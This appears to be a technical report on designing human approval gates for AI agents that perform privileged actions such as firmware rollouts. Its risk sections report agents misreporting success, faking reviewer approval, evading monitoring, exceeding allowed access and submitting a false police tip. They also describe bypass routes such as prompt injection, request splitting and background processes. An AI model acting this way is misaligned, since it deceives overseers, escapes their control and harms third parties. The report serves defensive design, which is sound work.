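# Human approval gates for firmware updates and other privileged actions by AI agents

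## AI agents, privileged changes and the parts of an approval gate

An approval gate is a check that blocks an action until an authenticated human approves it. Engineers use these gates for AI agents because agents now change source code, reconfigure servers and install software on devices, which only trusted staff used to do. The gates matter most for privileged changes, meaning actions that need more authority than routine work and can do wide or lasting harm, such as replacing the firmware on thousands of machines at once.

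### From a model's output to a changed device

An agent is a program driven by a language model that takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the runtime gives it a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format (for example, a tool's name with a version number and a list of devices). The runtime reads the call, runs the matching code and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task ends. A tool call changes nothing outside the model until the runtime or a service behind it carries out the call, so an approval gate can sit between the call and its execution.

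Most agents act with permissions that belong to people. Ganesan (2026) observes in *Agent Authenticator* that a coding agent typically inherits whatever keys and access tokens are on its developer's machine. This is riskier than the developer using the same credentials, because agents read text from strangers as part of the job, start other programs that their own safeguards don't monitor, and work at machine speed with nobody checking each step.

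Firmware is the software stored inside a device that starts its hardware and runs its basic functions. A bad edit to a file is usually easy to undo because an earlier copy exists and the computer can still restore it. A bad firmware update, however, often breaks the part of the device needed to receive the repair. If the device no longer starts, or starts but can't reach the network, it can't receive remote commands, and someone has to travel to it with a cable. Malicious firmware is worse because it can block later updates or falsely report that it has installed them.

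Suppose a company runs 10,000 industrial gateways, small computers that connect pumps and factory machines to a network. Three AI agents maintain them. A coordinator divides up the work, a build agent turns source code into a firmware image (the complete file that a device installs), and a rollout agent sends images to the gateways. The agents propose version 4.2.1, which fixes a networking fault. If the new version disconnects 1% of the gateways, the company has to make 100 site visits.

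### Identity, permission and proof

An approval gate has to establish who is making a request and what they are allowed to do, which security engineers treat as separate questions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to certain information. A user can log in successfully and still have no right to change the firmware. The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which allows a human to judge whether the access is needed. An approval gate is a prescript in this sense, though the term never caught on.

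The proof comes from cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner combines the private key with the hash of a document to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly that document. An approver who signs the hash of the 4.2.1 image has therefore committed to that image and no other, though the signature is not evidence that the image works.

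Passwords and most access tokens are bearer credentials, secrets that work for whoever holds them. A service that receives one can't determine whether it came from the developer, the developer's agent or a thief.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, also from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, limits this kind of damage. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* paraphrase it as operating with "the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". An agent should therefore have only the authority its current task needs. The build agent needs to read source code and write an image to storage, but it doesn't need to contact the gateways. If it holds no credential for them, no error or attack on the build agent alone can reach them.

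Least privilege doesn't solve everything. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, which took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file of its own, so staff had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the records.

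According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who had licensed it, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the output destination. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object named on it. The user passes the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct output to it.

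Hardy remarks that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. The same can happen with an AI agent. A rollout agent that installs whatever image a work ticket mentions does no harm while it can reach only a test bench, but the same behaviour becomes dangerous, with no change to the agent itself, once someone gives it a credential for the whole fleet.

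Agents are more vulnerable than the compiler was. The compiler received the file name as a file name, but a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream of input, with no reliable barrier between them. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text where an agent will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction.

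### What can go wrong

The most likely problem is a simple mistake. The build agent might compile 4.2.1 for the wrong hardware revision, or the rollout agent might select all the gateways instead of the intended ten. Errors are harder to catch when the agent reports success anyway. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions from the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring at about the same rate. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. In other sessions, agents merged code into the main branch without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the 2% rate carried over to firmware work and sessions were independent, a release that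 took 50 sessions would have roughly a 64% chance of containing at least one severe misreport. A gate therefore can't accept an agent's own claim that the tests passed, and especially not its claim that someone approved the change.

An outsider may also steer the agent by prompt injection. A comment in a bug report or a line in a supplier's release notes could lead the rollout agent to request a different image from the one its operators intended. The request would still come from the right agent with the right credentials.

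An agent can also bypass a restriction in pursuit of its task without anyone steering it to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant whose user only wanted to get into a gym class. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal.

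*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes similar conduct by the company's Claude models during testing and everyday internal work. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

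In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders to indicate that it might have information. Its job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and the police site was one of those pages. Anderson (2026) reported the 18 July incident for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submission, and no check after the model blocked the request.

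CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* that Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July. The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report. Rijo adds that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred, so the report shows that this behaviour happens but not how often.

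Anthropic had already moved towards stopping actions in advance. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into suspicious and unsuspicious ones as they arise. When a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An approval gate holds every action of a listed kind, so unlike the classifier it does not have to recognise which ones are bad, but someone has to review each one, even if it is harmless.

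It is debatable how much such episodes should worry the owner of a gateway fleet. In September Anthropic assessed some more serious incidents from cybersecurity exercises and found that the models had stayed within the exercise they were given and never tried to conceal what they did. It thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. However, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. And in Zhang's sessions, which were ordinary coding work, some agents evaded monitoring. It seems unwise to let the safety of 10,000 devices depend on an agent's judgment of when to stop.

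If a bearer credential is enough by itself to install firmware, a thief who copies it from the build server can use it from anywhere, without going through the agent or the approval gate. Ganesan documents five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents' or developers' credentials leaked or were misused.

The last weak point is the approver, the named human whose decision the gate accepts. A tired approver may agree to a request without reading it, and a dishonest one may agree because it is harmful. Ganesan's design for approving agents' actions explicitly does not cover approvers who knowingly approve harm. The traditional answer is separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* illustrates it with a missile that takes two people to launch. Two approvers can still collude, or both skim the request.

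### One request through the gate

In the gateway company, version 4.2.1 would pass through the gate like this:

1. The rollout agent proposes the change. It makes a tool call asking to install the image with a particular hash on a particular list of gateways. At this stage it holds no credential that could install anything.
2. The enforcement point, a component outside the agent that can refuse to carry out an action, intercepts the call. Its rules class firmware installation as a privileged change, so it holds the request.
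3. The gate shows the request to the approver, an engineer on the company's staff, on a device that the agents don't control. The display gives the version, the hash, the gateways and the time, all taken from the held request itself. The agent's own account of why the update is a good idea may appear alongside, marked as the agent's.
4. The engineer approves by signing with a private key, ideally one inside a hardware token, a small device that signs only after a human act such as a touch. The product is an approval record: a signed statement of the exact action the engineer approved, for which agent and until when.
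5. A credential service checks the signature on the record and issues a short-lived credential. Its scope, the set of actions, resources and conditions it permits, covers this one installation on these gateways.
6. The rollout agent presents the credential and the enforcement point executes the change, after computing the image's hash afresh and comparing it with the hash in the approval record. If the build agent has meanwhile replaced the file, even with a better one, the two differ and the installation stops.
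7. A log outside the agents' reach records the request, the decision, the approver and the result. It also keeps refusals, which may be the first sign that someone is steering an agent.

The credential in step five does much of what Hardy wanted from a capability. It combines the object's name with the permission, so text the rollout agent reads later can't redirect that permission to another image. It doesn't protect against an image that was already faulty when the engineer approved it. If 4.2.1 contains a fault that neither the tests nor the engineer caught, all seven steps will work as intended and the gateways will still receive the faulty image.

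The sequence also assumes that there is no other way to reach the devices. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and companies tend to fall short of it by leaving old means of access in place. For example, if a configuration file on the build server contained an old administrator password that still worked, the rollout agent, or anyone who had copied the file, could install an image on the gateways directly, and the engineer would never see a request.

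## Where the gate sits and which actions it stops

The old administrator password provides a route to the devices that bypasses the gateway company's gate. The number of such routes depends largely on where the company puts the gate. It can go in the agent's prompt, the agent's own software, a proxy between the agent and its tools, or the service that carries out the action.

### Four places for the check

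The easiest option is a sentence in the prompt telling the agent never to install firmware without approval. An agent can break this rule without first gaining control of anything, because the rule is only text and nothing blocks a tool call that violates it. Prompt injection can also lead the model to ignore it.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a check between agents and their tools. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which runs a version of their system in production. Their agents worked on imitations of two ticketing systems with six data-handling rules in the prompt, and some of the tasks were deliberate attacks. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. With the prompt rules alone, 57.6% of trials failed, compared with 0.2%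 when the check was added. The whole evaluation included 3,621 trials on four models. With the check, agents completed fewer of their tasks (60.9%, down from 79.1%), but the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points. No human approver took part, so the result is a reason to move the rules out of the prompt but does not show how well people decide.

The runtime is a better place for the gate than the prompt, because ordinary code then makes the decision. In many coding agents, the runtime already compares each tool call with a list of permissions and asks the user about the doubtful ones. To avoid this check, an agent has to act through something other than a tool call or change the runtime, and neither is hard if it can run shell commands. It can start a background program that keeps running after the approved command ends, and nobody checks what that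 program does later. The agent also often runs under the same user account as the runtime, so it may be able to edit the permissions file.

A rule inside the agent's process is the weakest kind of code-enforced rule because the agent and the rule share memory, files and an account. *Agenra* (2026), which checks tool calls with a mathematically proved core, has the same limitation. Its barrier between agent and policy consists of objects inside one Python process, so it doesn't confine arbitrary Python code.

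A tool proxy, usually sold as an "agent gateway", is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. If the proxy runs on another machine, the agent can't edit it. To bypass it, the agent would need another network route to the devices and a credential they accept, and the company can remove both. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) shows how to close the route on Linux by having the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuse every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the check can add the credential to a web request after allowing the request, so the agent doesn't have to hold the credential.

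Without such measures, a proxy covers little. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and worked out which of them a check would cover in each of eight arrangements. A proxy in front of remote tools covers one path, the runtime's own permission system covers five, and a check in the kernel could cover 13. Only a kernel check could cover five of the paths, including background programs and jobs handed to the system's scheduler. Combining several checks above the kernel would still miss them.

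These counts measure coverage, not resistance to tampering, so the runtime's five paths don't make it a safer place for the gate than the proxy. The counts also come mostly from analysis, since the test runs exercised only four of the 15 paths. In those runs, the kernel product fell well short of the theoretical 13, leaving eight of 15 test actions unchecked, including all seven tool calls. Even a perfect kernel check would make a poor approval gate by itself, because its records contain file names and network addresses but not the tool or task behind them, which an engineer needs to know to make a sensible decision.

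The last possible location for the gate is the service that performs the action, which in the example is the fleet server that sends images to the gateways. If the fleet server is the only way to install firmware, then shell commands, scheduled jobs and forgotten scripts all have to go through it. To avoid a check there, the agent would have to control the fleet server or reach the gateways directly, which the old password would let it do. The drawback is that the fleet server has little information about where a request came from, such as which task it belongs to or what the agent read beforehand.

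The company therefore needs a check in two places. The proxy collects the context and sends the request to a human for approval, and the fleet server rejects any installation without a valid approval record. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In that design, the proxy suspends a call until a human approves it, and the cluster then validates the change again. A prompt rule is still useful because it reduces pointless requests, but the company shouldn't count it as protection.

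### Sorting actions by risk

If the gate stopped every tool call, engineers would spend much of their time approving routine actions such as log reads. A policy therefore has to define in advance which actions need approval, based mainly on four properties.

The first consideration in deciding which actions to gate is whether they can be reversed. *Kairos* (2026) distinguishes effects on stored state, which a system can stage and then discard, from effects on outside parties, which become irreversible as soon as they leave the system. Firmware updates involve both kinds. The company can delete an image from its build server, but once a gateway has started the image, undoing the update depends on the gateway still working. A useful test is whether the company could reverse the change without relying on the part it has just changed.

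The worst case grows with the number of systems an action affects. If a rollout agent sends out an image that disables every device it reaches, recovery requires ten site visits if the image went to ten gateways and 10,000 if it went to all 10,000. The kind of system also matters. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a policy under which an agent may make changes freely in development, must notify someone in staging, and needs approval in production. The policy requires approval for deletion even in development and prohibits it in production.

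Some actions are small and easy to undo but give the agent more privileges. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a deployed system for scientific computing, lets agents read freely and edit files in the user's project without asking. By default, an agent needs confirmation to write anywhere else in the home directory, because it could otherwise change its own permissions by editing one configuration file.

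The fourth property is confidence in the request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with five partner agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A gate can check for warning signs such as an unauthorized requester, a missing work ticket or a task in which the agent has read text from strangers. These signs should only make the gate stricter. If a convincing request could lower the requirement, attackers would write convincing requests. The gate should also ignore the agent's own statement that it is confident.

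The gate then has to combine the four judgments. Suppose it ranks the outcomes as allow (0), allow and log (1), ask one person (2), ask two people (3) and refuse (4). It should apply the strictest outcome that any property calls for:

outcome = max(reversibility, systems affected, privilege gained, doubt about the request)

The gate uses the highest score because averaging the scores could let a dangerous action through. For example, a request to give the rollout agent a new permission might score 1 for reversibility, 1 for systems affected, 4 for privilege and 2 for doubt. The average is 2, so one person could approve it, but the maximum is 4, so the gate refuses it. Millstone and colleagues apply the same principle to three outcomes (permit, defer and deny). They prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result and adding a restriction can never give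 an agent more access.

Applied to the gateway company, for requests that raise no particular doubt, the policy might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it remotely? | Systems affected | Privilege gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a gateway's diagnostic log | Nothing to undo | None | None | Allow |
| Compile 4.2.1 into an image | Yes | Build server | None | Allow and log |
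| Install 4.2.1 on a test-bench gateway | Not always, but the device is in the office | One, out of service | None | Allow and log |
| Restart one gateway in service | Usually | One | None | Ask one person |
| Install 4.2.1 on ten gateways in service | Only if they still connect | Ten | None | Ask one person |
| Install 4.2.1 on the other 9,990 | Only if they still connect | 9,990 | None | Ask two people |
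| Give the rollout agent a new permission | Yes, but perhaps too late | Possibly all | Yes | Refuse |
| Replace the bootloader on a gateway in service | No | One or more | Yes | Refuse |

Some of these are judgment calls. A log can contain a network password or text that an attacker planted, so the "allow" for reading logs assumes that the proxy removes secrets first. If the rollout agent has read an outsider's bug report during the task, the company might require two approvers for the ten gateways as well. Restarting one gateway is routine in an office but serious if the gateway controls a pump.

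The bootloader is the small program that runs first when a device starts and loads the firmware. If replacing it fails, the gateway can't start, and a malicious bootloader could control which firmware the device accepts from then on. The company might replace the bootloader once or twice in a device's life, so it loses little by having its engineers do this without an agent.

If nobody should ever approve an action, the policy should refuse it rather than ask a human. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that people often approve actions they should reject. Participants wrote rules for an agent that worked through a simulated day and sometimes went beyond its task. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under those rules, the participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. Every use of private data in the simulation was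 overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". The participants were not engineers protecting a fleet of devices, and approval fatigue may lead people to approve even more overreach over months of use.

### Default deny and unanswered requests

No policy lists every action, and two designs handle unlisted actions differently. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its deny rules first and its allow rules second, then sends whatever is left to a human. Millstone and colleagues block every call unless a rule makes it eligible. Sending unlisted actions to a human is convenient for a developer working on one laptop. It suits a fleet less well, because the gate has no prepared way to display an action that nobody anticipated, and the approver would be judging a raw command. The gateway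 company should refuse such actions and let an engineer write a rule if one is needed.

The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether a timed-out request ends or stays on hold, whereas Millstone and colleagues deny it. Ending the request is safer for firmware because the fleet may change while a request waits over a weekend. Some gateways may go offline, and others may receive a different version. The agent can propose the update again on Monday with a current list. Treating silence as consent would be the worst choice, because anyone able to steer the agent could submit a request at three in the morning and wait for it to time out.

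Letting requests expire can delay actions, so the gate might alert a second approver after 30 minutes and close the request after four hours. Urgent security fixes need a separate procedure.

The gate also has to tell the agent when a request fails. *Kairos* warns that an agent may otherwise continue as if the action had succeeded, and the coordinator could then report the networking fault as fixed on gateways that never received 4.2.1. It is less clear how much detail the agent should get. In Millstone and colleagues' design, it receives only a generic failure or a "pending" status, never the policy's reasons, which the engineers can read in the log. Giving the agent those reasons would help a well-behaved agent correct its request, but it would also help an agent looking for a way around the restriction, as Claude did in some of Anthropic's incidents.

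If the gate crashes or can't load its policy, it should refuse every action. A gate that has failed open can look normal from outside, so the company should test it. Toyoda and colleagues begin each measurement by sending an action that the policy must deny, and continue only once the check has refused it and recorded the refusal. The gateway company could do the same every morning with a dummy firmware image.

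### Who may change the rules, and who may approve

Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect approve anything, so a policy change should need at least as many approvers as the most dangerous action it could permit. Millstone and colleagues divide the authority between the owner of a service, who sets the maximum that any agent may do there, and the developers of each agent, who can only narrow it. At the gateway company, the operations team would own the fleet's policy, and the rollout agent's developers could add restrictions but not remove them. The company also has to protect where it stores the policy. If the file sits in a repository that the build agent can write to, the agent can change the rules with an ordinary commit.

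Approval policies can also loosen gradually without anyone deciding that they should. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that a system could learn its thresholds from user behaviour, so that if a user always approves web searches, it would stop requesting approval for them. This is reasonable for web searches, but under the same rule, an engineer who approved 50 firmware updates without reading them would cause the gate to stop requiring approval for firmware updates.

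Self-approval takes several forms. *Agenra* rules out the simplest, an agent approving its own request, by letting agents request actions but not approve them. A person can also approve their own request. For example, an engineer might tell the rollout agent to install 4.2.1 and then confirm the installation. This may be acceptable for ten gateways, because that engineer probably understands the request best and can still notice if the agent proposes something else. For the whole fleet, at least one of the two approvers should be someone who neither started the task nor wrote the code. The gate must count people rather than accounts, or an engineer with both an ordinary and an administrator account could give both approvals.

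### Splitting a large action into small ones

An agent could get around the table's two-approver requirement by splitting a large update into small requests. Installing 4.2.1 on 9,990 gateways takes two approvers, but the rollout agent could make 999 requests for ten gateways each, and one approver could sign them all. The agent might do this without bad intent, because small batches succeed and large ones get stuck.

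The usual remedy is a running total. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent and session a budget for the number of changes in a given time window. This catches a sudden burst but misses changes made slowly. With a limit of ten gateways an hour, an agent could update all 10,000 in about 42 days. A coordinator that can create new agents might also get a fresh budget with each one. It is better to count the gateways updated with each image over the life of the release, regardless of which agent makes the request, and to require approval from two people once the total passes ten.

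The total is only reliable if the gate handles requests one at a time. Otherwise two requests for ten gateways could arrive together, both be checked against a total of zero, and both pass. Millstone and colleagues require this ordering for any rule that depends on history, though their released software doesn't implement rules based on totals.

*RATION* (2026) withholds a call when a measured quantity exceeds its limit, then prompts the agent to reread the user's request and propose the call again if it is necessary. That may help an agent that has lost track of its task, but an agent under an attacker's influence would just propose the call again, so the firmware gate should send the call to a person for approval.

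An agent can also split an action into steps of different types. Copying a file to a gateway, changing a setting and restarting the device may each look minor, but together they install firmware. The policy should therefore treat any write to firmware storage as an installation, whatever the tool is called.

### What official bodies ask for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory. It states that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval and must not leave that decision to the agent. Agents should not carry out high-impact actions without prior approval. The guidance lists system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deletion of critical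 records as examples of actions that deserve a checkpoint. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review.

The guidance doesn't define "high-impact" or set thresholds for it. The agencies tell each organisation to classify its agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, much like the sorting above, so two companies could put the ten-gateway update in different tiers and both be following the advice. The guidance is more specific about defaults. An agent should stop and escalate to a human when a situation is uncertain, and it should never be able to change its own privileges. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at startup, since an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision after circumstances have changed.

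For moderate-stakes actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest approval by several agents, with a human added for high-stakes ones. But agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake, and some agents in Zhang's coding sessions falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Agreement among agents can filter out bad requests before they reach a person, but the gateway company shouldn't accept it in place of the one approver in its table.

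The guidance also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this means the company shouldn't have a rollout agent for devices that run factory machines. The guidance could also be read more leniently, because it asks for controls that stop an agent on low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. The agents could then prepare and test 4.2.1, but would need human approval at the point where the risk begins. The strict reading seems closer to what the agencies meant.

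The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its article on human oversight does not require a human to approve each action in advance. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

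An approval gate could supply part of this oversight, but the company would still need a way to stop a rollout under way. To halt it safely, the company would start no new updates and let any gateway that is already writing an image finish, because interrupting a write could leave a device unable to boot.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved its start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last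 updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published standard and describes the rest as still under development.

It is unclear whether Article 14 would cover the gateway agents. In critical infrastructure, an AI system counts as high-risk only if it serves as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as an example that qualifies. It excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the tool controls no safety function. The gateway agents also do maintenance, which suggests that they fall outside, but the rollout agent replaces the software on the device instead of only making predictions. If some of the gateways shut off a water pump when the pressure gets too high, the company would need legal advice before assuming that Article 14 doesn't apply.

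## What an approval covers: the signed record, the check before execution and the log

Before starting an installation, the fleet server has to check whether it is the one an engineer approved. An ordinary log entry isn't enough for this check. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that reads "Alice approved", which doesn't show what file Alice reviewed or what version of the policy applied.

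An approval to "install 4.2.1" doesn't specify which image to install or which gateways should receive it. The build agent may have compiled 4.2.1 three times, including once before the last bug fix and once for a different hardware revision, and all three images would have the same version number. If the engineer instead approves the image with a particular hash for ten listed gateways, any other image or gateway requires a new approval.

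European payment rules already link the code confirming a remote payment to the amount and the payee (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, *Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). The customer must see both, and changing either one makes the code invalid.

### The fields of an approval record

For the ten gateways, the approval record could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
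|---|---|---|
| Approver | Engineer 14, signing key 2 | An unauthorized person's approval might count |
| Agent | Rollout agent | Another agent could use the approval |
| Session | Task 8841 | The same agent could use it in a later, unrelated task |
| Service | Production fleet server | An approval meant for a test server could work in production |
| Tool | Install firmware | The agent could use it for a different operation |
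| Arguments | Image hash, no forced restart | The agent could swap the image or add an option |
| Target | Serial numbers of ten gateways | The update could go to other gateways |
| Scope | One installation per gateway, only over version 4.2.0 | The agent could overwrite a newer version |
| Policy | Hash of the policy in force | An approval given under looser rules could still count |
| Nonce | A random number | Someone could use the approval twice |
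| Expiry | 16:30 today | The agent could install the image after conditions had changed |

Most of these fields also appear in a detailed proposal by Schrock (2026), *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has not adopted this individual draft. Schrock requires each nonce, a number that a system uses only once, to have at least 128 random bits so that nobody can guess it.

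An update to the other 9,990 gateways needs two approvers. Schrock has both engineers sign the same random identifier for the attempt, and the identifier must come from a component the fleet server trusts. Otherwise, an agent could combine one engineer's signature from Monday's abandoned attempt with another's from a new attempt on Tuesday and present them as a joint decision.

Kodathala and colleagues leave the agent's own explanation out of the data they hash, while Schrock allows a reason of up to 280 characters in the signed record, marked as the agent's claim. Including the explanation seems useful because investigators could later prove what the agent told the engineer, but the fleet server should ignore it when deciding whether to proceed.

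Most of the 15 systems in the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user to approve each command or call, but some let the user approve a whole plan, or everything of a certain kind for the rest of a session. Kodathala and colleagues offer an "allow similar" option that can be used a limited number of times. It lets an amount vary up to a cap and some free text change, but every other argument, including any recipient or file path, stays fixed.

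They tested the option on simulated approvers, with an agent that tried to reuse an approval for a new recipient. The option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the main fields. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver agreed to 30% of requests without reading them, because one careless approval also covered later requests. The gateway company can do without the option because it rarely updates firmware.

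### From the record to a hash

The approver signs a hash of the record, so every program that handles the record has to compute the same hash. Programs usually store such records in JSON, a text format made of named fields. But two programs can write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, which produces different hashes for the same content.

A canonical encoding solves this by allowing only one way to write each record. Both proposals use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and fixes the format of numbers. They then apply SHA-256, a standard hash function:

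h = SHA-256(JCS(record))

Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of following JCS. As a result, three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another language. The error is safe because the checker would reject a valid approval rather than accept a false one. The gateway company can avoid it by using only text and whole numbers.

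Named fields also prevent different records from producing the same signed text. If a program joined the values together without field names, hardware revision 1 with batch 23 and hardware revision 12 with batch 3 would both become "123", and the same signature would cover either one.

Canonical encoding doesn't detect when two different texts mean the same thing, or when the meaning of one text changes. The file path "images/latest" may lead to one image at noon and another at one o'clock. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues therefore converts paths to a full, standard form before hashing and rejects unrecognised arguments. For firmware, the record should contain the hash of the image itself, with the path included only for convenience. It should also list the target devices by serial number, because a group called "pilot" can gain members after the approval.

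The engineer's hardware token then signs data that includes h. According to Schrock, a valid signature shows that a key registered to the approver signed this exact action. It doesn't show that the engineer understood the request or that the installation took place.

### The check before execution

Between approval and execution, the build agent may replace the image or the company may tighten its policy. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The fleet server therefore has to compare the record with the actual action immediately before the action starts.

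The safest approach is to accept the arguments only once. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gate stores the call when it first arrives. After approval, the agent sends only a reference number, and the gate executes the stored call. If the agent resends arguments that differ from the stored ones, the gate rejects the call. The fleet server must still hash the image file and verify the signature, using a public key from the company's own directory rather than one that arrived with the request.

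Sources disagree about which policy version should apply if the policy changes before execution. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the version when the transaction begins and use it throughout. Schrock requires the service to re-evaluate its current policy and refuse if the hash differs from the signed one. Suppose the company learns at noon that 4.2.1 may damage one hardware revision and blocks it on that revision. Under a fixed policy, an approval from 11:50 would still allow the update, so Schrock's rule is better for firmware, although it means repeating some approvals.

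Bindschaedler and colleagues also cover approvers who change a request. If the engineer removes two gateways from the list before approving it, the record contains the hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run. They reconstructed such records from 271,035 past decisions and events in code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that the format can represent real work, but they did not compare it with an approval system in use.

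Many agent runtimes don't make this comparison reliably. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and could test eight approval mechanisms for it. Three ran only what the user had approved. A fourth did so unless someone could write to its stored session data. In the other four, a different action could run after the approval. By their reading, none of the ten runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

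In their scripted tests, replacing the arguments or reusing an old approval worked every time against approvals that weren't tied to an action, and never against their own design. They call this result expected, since a gate that compares hashes rejects any that don't match. They also proved the matching property with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. The proof assumes that the approver decides from the gate's own display, that nobody else can register a key in the approver's name, and that the page shows the request accurately.

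### Using an approval once

The fleet server has to mark an approval as used and start the installation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous copies of the request could both pass, the same risk as with the running total of updated gateways. The list of used approvals must be stored where the agent's runtime can't reset it. In five of the audited mechanisms, an approval worked a second time after the auditors restored an earlier saved state of the run. Schrock adds that single use holds only among services that share one such list. If the company ran two fleet servers with separate databases, each could accept the same approval once.

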